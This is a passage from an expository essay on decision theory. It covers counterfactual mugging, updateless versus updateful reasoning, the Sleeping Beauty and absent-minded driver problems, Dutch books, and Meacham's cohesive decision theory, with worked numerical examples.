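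Her claim that excluded outcomes are irrelevant depends partly on her using expected utility. Economists have long known that such outcomes can affect a later choice under some rival rules. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, argues that for agents who follow such rules and want to keep to their plans, the decisions they would have made in excluded cases matter as well as the outcomes. So an agent who cares about excluded cases need not be confused. This doesn't help much with the mugging, where the agent does maximise expected utility and the predictor links the cases.

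A more direct reply is that the heads case does exist. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* remarks that updatelessness about ordinary facts fits well with modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Dai went further in 2009, suggesting that a general decision theory should by default consider all mathematical structures, since we can't rule out that they all exist physically. If either view is right, someone very like you gets the $10,000. But the case for paying then depends on a disputed claim about what exists, and a person who cares only about her own bank balance still gains nothing from a rich counterpart in another world. Dai also allowed that we might care about such structures directly, whether or not they exist. The case for paying would then not need the claim about existence, but the refuser can answer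 that she doesn't care about them.

Neal's doubt about whether you are the real chooser or a conscious simulation can also arise here, if the predictor forecasts your choice by simulating you after the coin lands heads. If you think you are equally likely to be either, and you care about the real person's money, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. This calculation doesn't count any case that your evidence has ruled out. However, the predictor would have to tell the simulation that the coin landed tails, which fits poorly with the assumption that the predictor is completely honest. A predictor who instead studied your character would give you no reason to think you might be a simulation, so this argument supports paying only for some methods of prediction.

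*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* offers a reply that makes no claim about other worlds. It describes paying as loyalty to your past self, who would have wanted you to pay. You resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and you keep that resolution when the request comes, as you might get up early because you told yourself to the night before. The post allows that paying may be irrational by the standards of decision theory. The loyalty account explains how a sensible person could hand over the $100, but it gives someone who never made the resolution no reason to pay. The post's author ultimately thinks the approach fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it was meant to set aside.

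### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In one variant of the mugging, people who pay seem able to cite a benefit they actually receive. A perfectly accurate predictor tosses a fair coin and tells you the result. Whichever way the coin landed, the predictor asks you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid after the opposite result.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average |
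|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent who always pays ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, while one who never pays ends up with nothing. Suppose an agent considers only cases that match what she has seen, and treats what she would have done after heads as fixed, whatever she does after tails. She will refuse after tails because paying costs $100, and she would have refused after heads for the same reason. She is therefore certain to end up with $9,900 less than if she always paid.

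An agent does not need an updateless theory to pay in this variant, though. The two requests are so alike that paying after one result is good evidence that you would have paid after the other. An updateful EDT agent pays if doing so raises by more than one percentage point the probability that it would have paid after the other result, since its expected reward then rises by more than $100. It gets its reward in the case that happened, as a one-boxer does in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent refuses, because paying now has no effect on the forecast.

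The evidence is weaker when the requests are less alike. If the price is $200 after tails and still $100 after heads, an agent might consistently pay the lower price and refuse the higher one. Paying $200 may then be little evidence about whether it would pay $100 after heads, so an updateful EDT agent may refuse. An updateless agent pays in either case and ends up with $9,900 after heads or $9,800 after tails.

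Even this version does not support paying in Nesov's case. It shows that what you would *do* in an excluded case can affect what you receive in the actual one. To justify paying Nesov's predictor, what you would *receive* in the excluded case must also count. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, and so pay both ways in the variant but refuse Nesov's predictor.

In the table, paying only after tails has the same payoffs as paying in the original mugging, and paying only after heads has those payoffs with heads and tails swapped. The variant therefore combines two muggings, each with an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Accepting both leaves you better off however the coin lands, so you can accept them without assigning a probability to either result. If you accept only one, you have to weigh a loss after one result against a gain after the other, and in Nesov's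 original case you already know that the coin landed on the losing side. The variant refutes the view that excluded cases are never relevant, but it does not answer the narrower objection.

### Updating as a change in what you care about

People who refuse to pay and people who pay may disagree about values rather than reasoning. In Nesov's problem, updating on tails leads to the same act as keeping your prior but no longer caring what happens after heads, because rescaling the remaining probabilities doesn't change which option is best. On this reading, someone who refuses doesn't care about the worlds her observation has ruled out.

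It also makes room for a middle position, because caring comes in degrees. Let *w* be the weight you give to a dollar in the excluded case, compared with a dollar in the case you are in. Paying is then better when

w(1 − q)(2p − 1)R > qx.

An updateless agent has w = 1, and a refuser who cares nothing for excluded cases has w = 0. With Nesov's sums, a fair coin and a perfect predictor, any weight above 0.01 justifies paying. If the reward were only $101, the weight would have to be above 0.99. Someone with a weight of one half would pay in the first deal and refuse in the second, which may be close to what many people would do. Under a related proposal, your concern for other people covers excluded cases in full, while your concern for yourself covers only cases consistent with what you have observed. You would then refuse to pay for a reward to yourself, but might pay if the $10,000 would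 have gone to someone else.

Partial caring reduces the conflict with your earlier self but does not remove it. Before the toss, you would give both results equal weight, so the $101 deal would be worth 50 cents to you. After tails, you would refuse to pay, as the predictor would have foreseen. Critics can ask why hearing the result should change your values when information ordinarily changes only beliefs. The refuser can reply that her values never changed, because she has always cared only about what actually happens, and before the toss the actual result might have been heads.

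That reply treats updating as a change of belief after all, and the two descriptions can lead to different acts. They lead to the same act in Nesov's problem because your policy doesn't affect whether the predictor asks you to pay. In transparent Newcomb, your policy affects whether you see a full box. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and you see a full box, but you keep your prior and count every case in which the box is empty as worth zero. The policy of taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010. You would therefore take one box, whereas an updateful agent would take both.

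The choice also depends on the value of zero assigned to the empty-box cases. If you rated every one of them as highly as winning $2,000,000, one-boxing would be worth $990,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $1,010,000. Two-boxing would be worth $10,010 + 0.99 × $2,000,000 = $1,990,010, so you would take both boxes. Even if you are indifferent among the excluded cases, you still have to decide how good they are compared with the case you are in, which an updateful agent never has to do.

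## Decisions made more than once: forgetting and copies

An updateful agent can also miss the best policy when nobody is predicting its choices. This can happen if the agent faces the same decision several times and cannot tell the occasions apart, because it forgets or because copies of it are also choosing. One entry of its policy then controls several actions, and the agent has to form a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which person or copy it is, or what moment it is in. Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs, and the rule an agent uses affects whether EDT or CDT works well for it.

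### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He must take the second exit off the highway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

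He cannot plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he won't know which is which. If he plans to leave whenever he sees an exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

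4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

When he reaches an exit, he learns nothing new, since he was certain to reach one, but he has to consider which exit it is. If he made many trips with p = 2/3, he would reach the first exit every time and the second exit on two trips out of three. Three-fifths of the exits he reached would be first exits, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a *credence* (degree of belief) of 3/5 that he is at the first.

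A CDT driver assumes that his current choice does not affect what he does at the other exit, where he expects to follow his plan.

- Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. For any *p*, the advantage of continuing over leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², and the denominator is the number of exits he expects to reach. A CDT driver with this kind of credence is therefore indifferent exactly where the slope is zero, which here is where the policy's expected payoff peaks.

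An EDT driver treats the probability he uses now as evidence of the probability he will use at the next exit. With a credence of 3/5 in the first exit, he values continuing with probability *p* at

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. But if he expects to continue only a third of the time, he is less likely to have got as far as the second exit, so his credence in the first rises to 3/4 and the best *p* becomes 1/2. His credence and his choice fit each other only at p = 4/9. That policy was worth about 1.19 in the bar, compared with 1.33 for the best one. If he also lets his credence vary with each *p* as he considers it, he chooses about 0.53, which was worth about 1.28. Either way, he abandons a plan he had good reason to make, although neither his information nor his preferences have changed.

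Piccione and Rubinstein thought it obvious that the driver should commit to the plan he made in the bar. They had no firm view on how he should reason at the exit, and saw some appeal both in treating his choice at the other exit as fixed and in treating it as matching his present one.

### Halfers and thirders

The driver's credence of 3/5 came from counting exits. The best-known debate over whether to count this way is about the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga introduced to the literature in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

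*Halfers* answer one half, reasoning that Beauty knew she would wake whichever way the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the toss by waking. *Thirders* answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Each answer suggests a general rule. Let P(*w*) be the prior probability of a possible world *w*, and let N(*w*) be the number of moments in *w* when someone in your position has exactly your present evidence.

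- Thirder rule: give each world a credence proportional to P(w) × N(w).
- Halfer rule: rule out the worlds where N(w) is zero, and keep the others in proportion to P(w).

Some halfers instead hold the credences that David Lewis defended, which Armstrong (2017) sets out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*: one half for heads and Monday, and one quarter each for tails and Monday and for tails and Tuesday. If a Lewisian halfer then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to ½ ÷ ¾ = 2/3. That credence stays at one half for "double halfers", who follow the halfer rule above, and rises from one third to one half for thirders.

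In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (June 2026), Ackermans imagines that Beauty dreams while she is asleep and has a credence of one half in heads during the dream. Finding that the researchers have woken her today is evidence for tails, because after heads they would leave her asleep on one of the two days. Her credence in heads should therefore fall below one half. With two further assumptions about what Beauty believes while dreaming, Ackermans derives the thirder's answer.

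### Bets that expose a bad combination

One way to test the rules is to see whether they lead Beauty into a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Rachael Briggs devised one for thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. She takes it because it is worth 15 cents on average. Each time she wakes, she is offered another bet that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails.

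An EDT thirder assumes that if she takes the waking bet now, she also takes it at any other awakening. She therefore expects to win $5.10 twice if the coin landed tails:

1/3 × (−$19.90) + 2/3 × $10.20 = +$0.17.

She accepts, and ends up $4.70 poorer however the coin landed. If it landed heads, she wins $15.20 and loses $19.90. If it landed tails, she loses $14.90 and wins $10.20.

A CDT thirder counts only her current bet, which she values at 1/3 × (−$19.90) + 2/3 × $5.10 = −$3.23. An EDT halfer counts both tails bets but gives tails a credence of 1/2, so she values accepting at 1/2 × (−$19.90) + 1/2 × $10.20 = −$4.85. Both values are negative, so both agents decline. On Sunday, a policy of accepting the waking bet was also worth −$4.85.

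To see why these two agree, suppose that a bet pays X(w) each time you take it in world *w*. A policy of always taking it is worth

Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w).

The number of occasions, N(w), appears once. A CDT thirder includes it in her credences, and an EDT halfer includes it in her payoffs. An EDT thirder includes it in both, so she gives too much weight to worlds with many occasions. A CDT halfer leaves it out. The table applies all four combinations to the waking bet and the driver. In the driver's case, the EDT thirder adjusts his credence after each choice, as described above.

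| Combination | How many times N(w) counts | Value of Beauty's waking bet | Driver's settled probability of continuing | Its value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfer | none | −$7.40 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| CDT, thirder | once | −$3.23 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT, halfer | once | −$4.85 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT, thirder | twice | +$0.17 | 4/9 | 1.19 |

The CDT halfer avoids Briggs's bets but accepts others that guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes two such bets, devised by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty is offered a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each awakening, she is offered one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A CDT halfer thinks every bet is fair, so she takes them all if a few cents are added to the prizes. She loses about $5 whichever way the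 coin lands, because she makes the waking bet once after heads and twice after tails. An EDT halfer declines the waking bet because she expects to lose $20 after tails and win only $10 after heads. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing on this basis, arguing that CDT is the wrong theory to use in Beauty's situation.

A Dutch book counts against Beauty only if the bookmaker uses no information that she lacks. Suppose a bookmaker offers a thirder a bet on tails only on Mondays. He could guarantee her a loss this way only if she didn't know his plan. If she did, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday, and her credence in tails would drop to one half. Briggs's and Hitchcock's bets avoid this problem because the bookmaker makes the same offer at every awakening.

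These bets also assume that Beauty cares equally about the money she wins on each day, which Armstrong points out is not obvious. On Monday, she might not give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self, who won't remember Monday, can have three. If Beauty were an EDT thirder who cared about her average winnings per awakening, she would count $5.10 for tails instead of $10.20 and would decline Briggs's waking bet. Armstrong concludes that nobody can work out Beauty's beliefs or her decision theory from her choices alone, and proposes to find the right decisions without assigning self-locating probabilities.

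### The calculator

Double counting can happen without memory loss. Anthony DiGiovanni's post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a case by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In it, you think a mathematical statement is equally likely to be true or false. You check it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator shows "true". You should now be 99% confident, so it seems you should risk up to $99 to win $1.

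Suppose, however, that the universe is so large that a vast number of copies of you, *M* in all, are checking the same statement on calculators like yours. You care about the total money that they all make, and you expect every copy who saw "true" to bet as you do. If the statement is true, 0.99*M* copies saw "true". If it is false, only 0.01*M* did. An EDT agent who has updated to 99% values a bet that wins $1 or loses $*L* at

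0.99 × 0.99*M* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*M* × $*L*,

which is positive whenever *L* is below 9,801. It therefore bets as though it were about 99.99% confident. It would happily risk $1,000 to win $1, expecting a total gain of about $0.88 × *M*.

Under the prior, that policy has an expected value of ½ × 0.99*M* × $1 − ½ × 0.01*M* × $1,000, or about −$4.51 × *M*. Betting is worthwhile only if *L* is below 99, which matches the odds that seemed right at first. The updateful agent used the calculator's reliability twice, once to revise its credence and again to count how many copies would bet.

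The thirder rule gives the 99% credence here, so a CDT thirder, who ignores the other copies, bets at the right odds. An EDT agent using the halfer rule also bets at the right odds, but its credence stays at 50%. Some copies see "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the halfer rule eliminates neither possibility. The agent bets at 99 to 1 only because it expects 99 times as many copies to be betting if the statement is true. Someone who thinks a reliable calculator's answer should change your mind will see this as a serious drawback of the halfer rule, even though the agent bets well.

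Christiano holds that an EDT agent should calculate expected utilities from its prior, without first updating its beliefs. What we call updating then describes the odds at which the agent ends up betting.

### What the pairing results establish

These examples fit a general result. Call a policy *ex ante optimal* if it is best in expectation as judged from the prior. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an agent already following such a policy never has a reason to depart from it if it uses CDT with the thirder rule. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, set out the full chain, which holds for both combinations:

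- Every ex ante optimal policy is stable for an EDT agent who uses the double halfer rule.
- Every policy that is stable for that agent is also stable for a CDT agent who uses the thirder rule.

A policy is "stable" here if an agent who expects to follow it finds no better choice on any occasion that may arise. The results assume that the agent can randomise afresh on each occasion and that a single payoff measures success across all occasions. They also assume that an EDT agent expects to choose the same way on every occasion it cannot tell apart from the present one, while a CDT agent expects its choices on those occasions to stay as planned. Both take their choices on all other occasions as fixed.

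Neither statement holds in reverse, so an agent can be stuck with a poor policy. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, you win $5 by going left, then right, then choosing X, and $1 by going right at once and then choosing Y. A middle option leads to nothing whether you then choose X or Y. You can't tell the first left-or-right choice from the second, and when you choose between X and Y, you don't remember how you got there.

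Suppose an agent expects to take the middle option and then choose X. A CDT thirder keeps to this plan, because changing a single choice to left or right wins nothing. An EDT halfer abandons the middle option, because tossing a coin between left and right both times gives her a 25% chance of $5. But she also gets stuck if she expects to go right and then choose Y. That policy pays $1, and she cannot improve on it by changing only how she chooses between left and right, or only how she chooses between X and Y. She would have to change both together to get the expected $1.25. UDT1.1 avoids this kind of coordination failure by choosing the whole policy at once.

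The guarantee is stronger when each occasion adds its own payoff to the total, as Beauty's bets do. Conitzer shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that a CDT thirder then always achieves the highest payout as judged beforehand, while a halfer sometimes does not.

### When the other occasion looks different

Pairing EDT with halfing relies on a choice being evidence only about occasions that look exactly the same. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties*, Conitzer removes that condition. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again with no memory of Monday when she wakes on Tuesday, and she sees the colour of her room each time. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

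On Sunday, Beauty can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket worth $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely sequences remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders agree that the second coin landed "opposite" with probability 2/3. A CDT agent values the ticket at 2/3 × $33 − $24 = −$2 and declines it. An EDT agent reasons that nothing distinguishes white from black except the colour, so if she buys a ticket here she also buys one in a black room. She expects two tickets and a profit of $18 if the coin landed "opposite", and one worthless ticket otherwise:

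2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4.

She buys, and she buys in a black room for the same reason. If Tuesday's room is grey, she makes $22 on Sunday's ticket and loses $24 on the other. If it is not, she loses $20 on Sunday's ticket and makes a total of $18 on the other two. She loses $2 in both cases, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

Conitzer traces the agent's mistake to ignoring the sequence black then grey, the only one in which buying a ticket in a black room loses money. When she sees a white room, she rules out that sequence but still counts the profit from black rooms in the other two. On Sunday, the policy of buying the waking tickets has an expected value of ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3, so an updateless EDT agent would refuse them.

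An EDT agent could avoid the loss by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. If you see someone treat a person on her left kindly, you would normally expect her to be kind to people on her right. The argument still works if Beauty is only 99% sure that she would choose alike in both rooms. It also doesn't depend on amnesia, since two women who reason alike, wake in separate rooms and share a bank account would lose money in the same way.

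Briggs proved that EDT halfers are immune to Dutch books, but the proof assumed that Beauty has the same evidence each time she wakes. Conitzer's case shows that halfing protects an EDT agent only when that assumption holds, and Conitzer presents this as a serious objection to EDT itself. An updateless evidential theorist can instead blame the step of ruling out "black then grey", since an EDT agent who skips that step declines the tickets.

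### Treating yourself as the prediction

CDT does well with forgetful drivers and sleepers because a thirder's credences already account for the other occasions. Neal's argument that CDT favours one box if you might be the predictor's simulation relies on the same idea, and Cooper and colleagues put numbers on it. Suppose you give equal credence to being the real chooser and to being the simulation. As the simulation, you cause the predictor to put in $1,000,000 by taking one box. As the real chooser, you lose $1,000 by doing so. One-boxing is therefore ahead by

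½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Even a small suspicion is enough, because one-boxing is ahead whenever your credence in being the simulation exceeds 1/1,001.

Even a less reliable predictor can leave you unsure whether you are the simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe one that simulates you if a coin lands tails and fills the box at random if it lands heads, so it is right 75% of the time. There is one chooser after heads and two after tails, matching the number of awakenings in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder gives credence 1/3 to being the simulation and a halfer gives 1/4, and both would take one box under CDT.

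The argument is less convincing when the predictor does not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that something certain to act exactly as you do should count as a copy of you. They then ask how far this reasoning extends when another part of the world depends on your policy in a more complicated way. Let F(p) be the probability that that part acts in a given way if you act that way with probability *p*.

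In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who chooses twice and doesn't remember the first choice when she makes the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she herself cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave this way if, for each choice, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Two choices with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives credence 6/7 to being simulated.

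CDT then has three stable policies for her: always defecting, cooperating with probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with probability of about 0.88. The last is the best policy, with an expected utility of about 2.19, and the second is the worst, at about 1.68. The worst policy is stable because the slope of expected utility is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. A CDT agent who forms new beliefs about where she is can therefore justify the best policy if she already expects to follow it, but she may also justify a bad one.

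The method extends in stages:

- If F is a polynomial of a suitable kind, as in Dorothea's case, a fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly.
- If F is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, simulations can approximate it as closely as you like, and some stable policies of the approximate problems approach the best ones.
- If F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent can choose credences that match the slope without imagining any simulations. Every ex ante optimal policy is then stable for CDT.

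The differentiable case covers more problems than the polynomial one, but its credences are harder to see as beliefs about where the agent is. Infinitely many sets of credences satisfy the definition for the same problem, and all of them make the same policies stable. They seem to measure how strongly the world responds to a small change in policy.

The method fails when F has a jump, because a slope cannot represent one. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box if and only if your probability of taking one box is at least one half. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gets you the million every time and the extra $1,000 half the time. A CDT agent can keep to this policy only if it is indifferent between taking one box and two, so its credence that it is the prediction must exactly offset the $1,000. If the clear box held $2,000 instead, tossing a coin would still be best, but the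 same credence would no longer make the agent indifferent. Beliefs about where you are should not depend on how much money is in a box, so no single set of beliefs can fit both versions.

Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in one problem with a jump, the best policy is not stable for CDT under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest requirements. First, the theory must give some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, with the agent's action making that copy more likely to act in the same way. Second, it must give no credence to situations that cannot arise.

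### A defence of updating with EDT

DiGiovanni thinks an EDT agent may update by the thirder rule and accept the betting behaviour that follows. The objection is that Beauty is then certain to lose money on Briggs's bets. DiGiovanni replies that she is certain of this only when she considers both bets together on Sunday. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the Sunday bet, and she loses nothing by being a thirder. If she can't bind herself, she has already made the Sunday bet by the time she wakes, and she has only the waking bet to decide on.

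The figures support the defence. A waking thirder thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, so the bet she made on Sunday now has an expected result of 1/3 × $15.20 − 2/3 × $14.90 = −$4.87. If she also takes the waking bet, she is certain to lose $4.70. By her present beliefs, this is 17 cents better than refusing the bet, even though she knows she will lose money overall.

Critics can answer that she knew on Sunday exactly what she would believe on waking, yet she now pays to undo a bet she was glad to make. DiGiovanni replies that this is a complaint about *dynamic consistency*, which means doing what one's earlier plan prescribed, and that EDT requires only that an agent pick the best action still available. DiGiovanni accepts that someone who takes ex ante optimality as a basic principle need not be wrong, but thinks they cannot use the Dutch book as an independent argument for it.

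DiGiovanni does not object to the calculator's odds either. How likely a world is and how many people in it choose as you do are different facts, and both seem relevant to a choice. An agent who counts both may bet at odds that differ from its credences, but on this defence that is not an error.

DiGiovanni also argues that beliefs should not depend on one's decision theory. According to the pairing results, Beauty should assign heads a probability of one third if she follows CDT and one half if she follows EDT. If she is unsure which theory is right, it is unclear what she should believe about the coin. Her beliefs would also have to change with her values, since the double counting depends on her caring about her other awakenings. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject on which people use their ethics to decide what the world is like. There are independent arguments for counting observers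 as thirders do, and an agent who would only ever make one decision would still have reason to form sensible beliefs, even though she could never face a Dutch book. DiGiovanni adds that EDT halfers can also be Dutch-booked in Conitzer's coloured rooms case, so avoiding Dutch books would not be a good reason to become one.

The complaint about fitting beliefs to a decision theory has force against anyone who becomes a halfer only to make EDT give good results. It has less force against updateless EDT because, as DiGiovanni notes, such an agent's choices do not depend on which rule it uses to form self-locating beliefs. The agent can agree with the thirders about the coin, or accept the calculator's answer about the statement, and still choose its bets by the prior. The drawback is that a Beauty who is two-thirds confident of tails must bet as though heads and tails were equally likely, and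 then count each of her awakenings.

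## What an updateful agent would commit to if it could

An EDT agent would pay in advance to be unable to pay the termite predictor, and a CDT agent to be unable to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Each theory can therefore recommend steps that stop the agent from following it later. Defenders of updateless theories build an argument on this fact:

1. Before the observation, an updateful agent that could bind itself cheaply would bind itself to the policy that looks best at that moment.
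2. An agent that follows the same policy with nothing to bind it gets the same results and saves the cost of binding.
3. So an agent should act as though it had bound itself, even if it never did.

According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to had it considered that it might end up in this situation, so it should have no need for commitments.

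Critics can accept the first two steps and reject the third, because the second compares two kinds of agent while the third concerns a single act by an agent that did not bind itself. After the coin in the counterfactual mugging has landed tails, an updateful agent can agree that it would have been better off had it been bound to pay, and still see that paying now only loses $100. Parfit gave Gauthier the same kind of answer. The third step needs a further premise, such as that a theory is at fault if its own followers would want to stop following it.

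### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The theory of dynamic choice studies decisions that unfold over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how some situations can lead people to make a series of decisions that serves their long-term concerns very badly. Philosophers in this field distinguish three ways to handle a later choice that may conflict with an earlier plan.

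Suppose you can pay $50 to enter Nesov's coin game before the toss, or stay out. The predictor is perfect, and the sums are as before. You get $10,000 on heads if you would pay on tails, and you are asked for $100 on tails. Before the toss, entering and paying when asked has an expected value of $4,950 − $50 = $4,900. Entering and refusing is worth −$50, and staying out is worth $0. You are updateful, so if the coin lands tails you will prefer to keep the $100.

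A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. She enters intending to pay, but changes her mind after the coin lands tails. The predictor foresaw this, so she would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads.

A *sophisticated* chooser starts from the last choice and works backwards. She expects to refuse after tails, so she rules out the plan of entering and paying. Her remaining options are to lose $50 or stay out, so she stays out.

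A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it because she adopted it, even though she would otherwise prefer to keep the money. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990.

| Chooser | Before the toss | After tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | enters, planning to pay | refuses | −$50 |
| Sophisticated | stays out | no request | $0 |
| Resolute | enters, planning to pay | pays | $4,900 |

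Of the choosers who refuse the mugger, only the naive one is dynamically inconsistent, because only she abandons her plan. If entry were free and automatic, a sophisticated chooser would expect from the start to refuse to pay the $100, and would then refuse. She would never get the $10,000, but she would do what she had planned.

The objection to the updateful agent has to be that she would not choose to remain as she is. Before the coin toss, she would pay up to $4,950 for a pill that made her pay on tails. A resolute chooser who knows about the game beforehand doesn't need the pill, because she can plan to pay and will keep to her plan. In Nesov's version, she hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so she has no plan to keep unless she made a more general one earlier. An updateless agent pays in that version too, because its choice doesn't depend on having made a plan.

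### Why the lack of binding is no excuse

The sophisticated chooser can blame her bad result on her inability to bind herself, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in defending standard decision theory. They assumed that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham calls this assumption the *Binding Principle*.

Their best-known case is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of size one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the others, she gains by taking any given piece, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could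 bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop, which is worth almost 1. Eve learns nothing relevant along the way, so the trouble comes from judging each act separately, not from updating.

In another case, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, an EDT agent loses money because of what it learns before betting. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. If an EDT agent hears that it will win, it prefers the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If it hears that it will lose, it still prefers the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose 70 cents a game, or $7 over the series.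 A CDT agent ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing the predictor would also commit to betting on the Yankees.

Under the Binding Principle, neither Eve's expulsion nor the EDT agent's losses would count against the theories these agents follow. Meacham replies that a case with binding is a different decision problem, because the agent has more options, and that good results in it don't make bad results in the original case less troubling. He compares the excuse to a defence of CDT in the story of Death and the two cities. A CDT agent could escape half the time by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict, but this doesn't help an agent who has no such coin. Omniscience would also be useful, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad results for agents who lack it.

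"Binding" can mean either having an extra option that leads straight to a plan's outcome or having the willpower to carry the plan out. Meacham points out that the excuse needs the first meaning. Willpower doesn't help Eve while she follows standard decision theory, because the plan to stop at a hundred pieces requires her to violate the theory at the next piece.

Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a bad result is not a fault in any particular rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. He constructs a rule that avoids the disasters without binding, to show that this principle doesn't rescue standard theory.

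### Cohesive decision theory

The rule is the one Meacham called committal decision theory in his draft. In the published paper he calls it *cohesive decision theory*. It ranks "comprehensive strategies", which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's probabilities, utilities and options at the time. The value of a strategy π is

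Σ P₀(w : π) × u₀(w),

summing over possible worlds *w*, where P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present problem. The colon is the placeholder from Meacham's template for ordinary expected utility, and filling it in evidentially or causally gives the two versions of the rule.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities when it now has better ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by the agent's current probabilities, the question assumes that standard theory is right. If "reasonable" means doing what cohesive theory prescribes, the agent is already being reasonable. He adds that what the agent has learned still affects what it does, because a strategy can assign different acts to different current probabilities.

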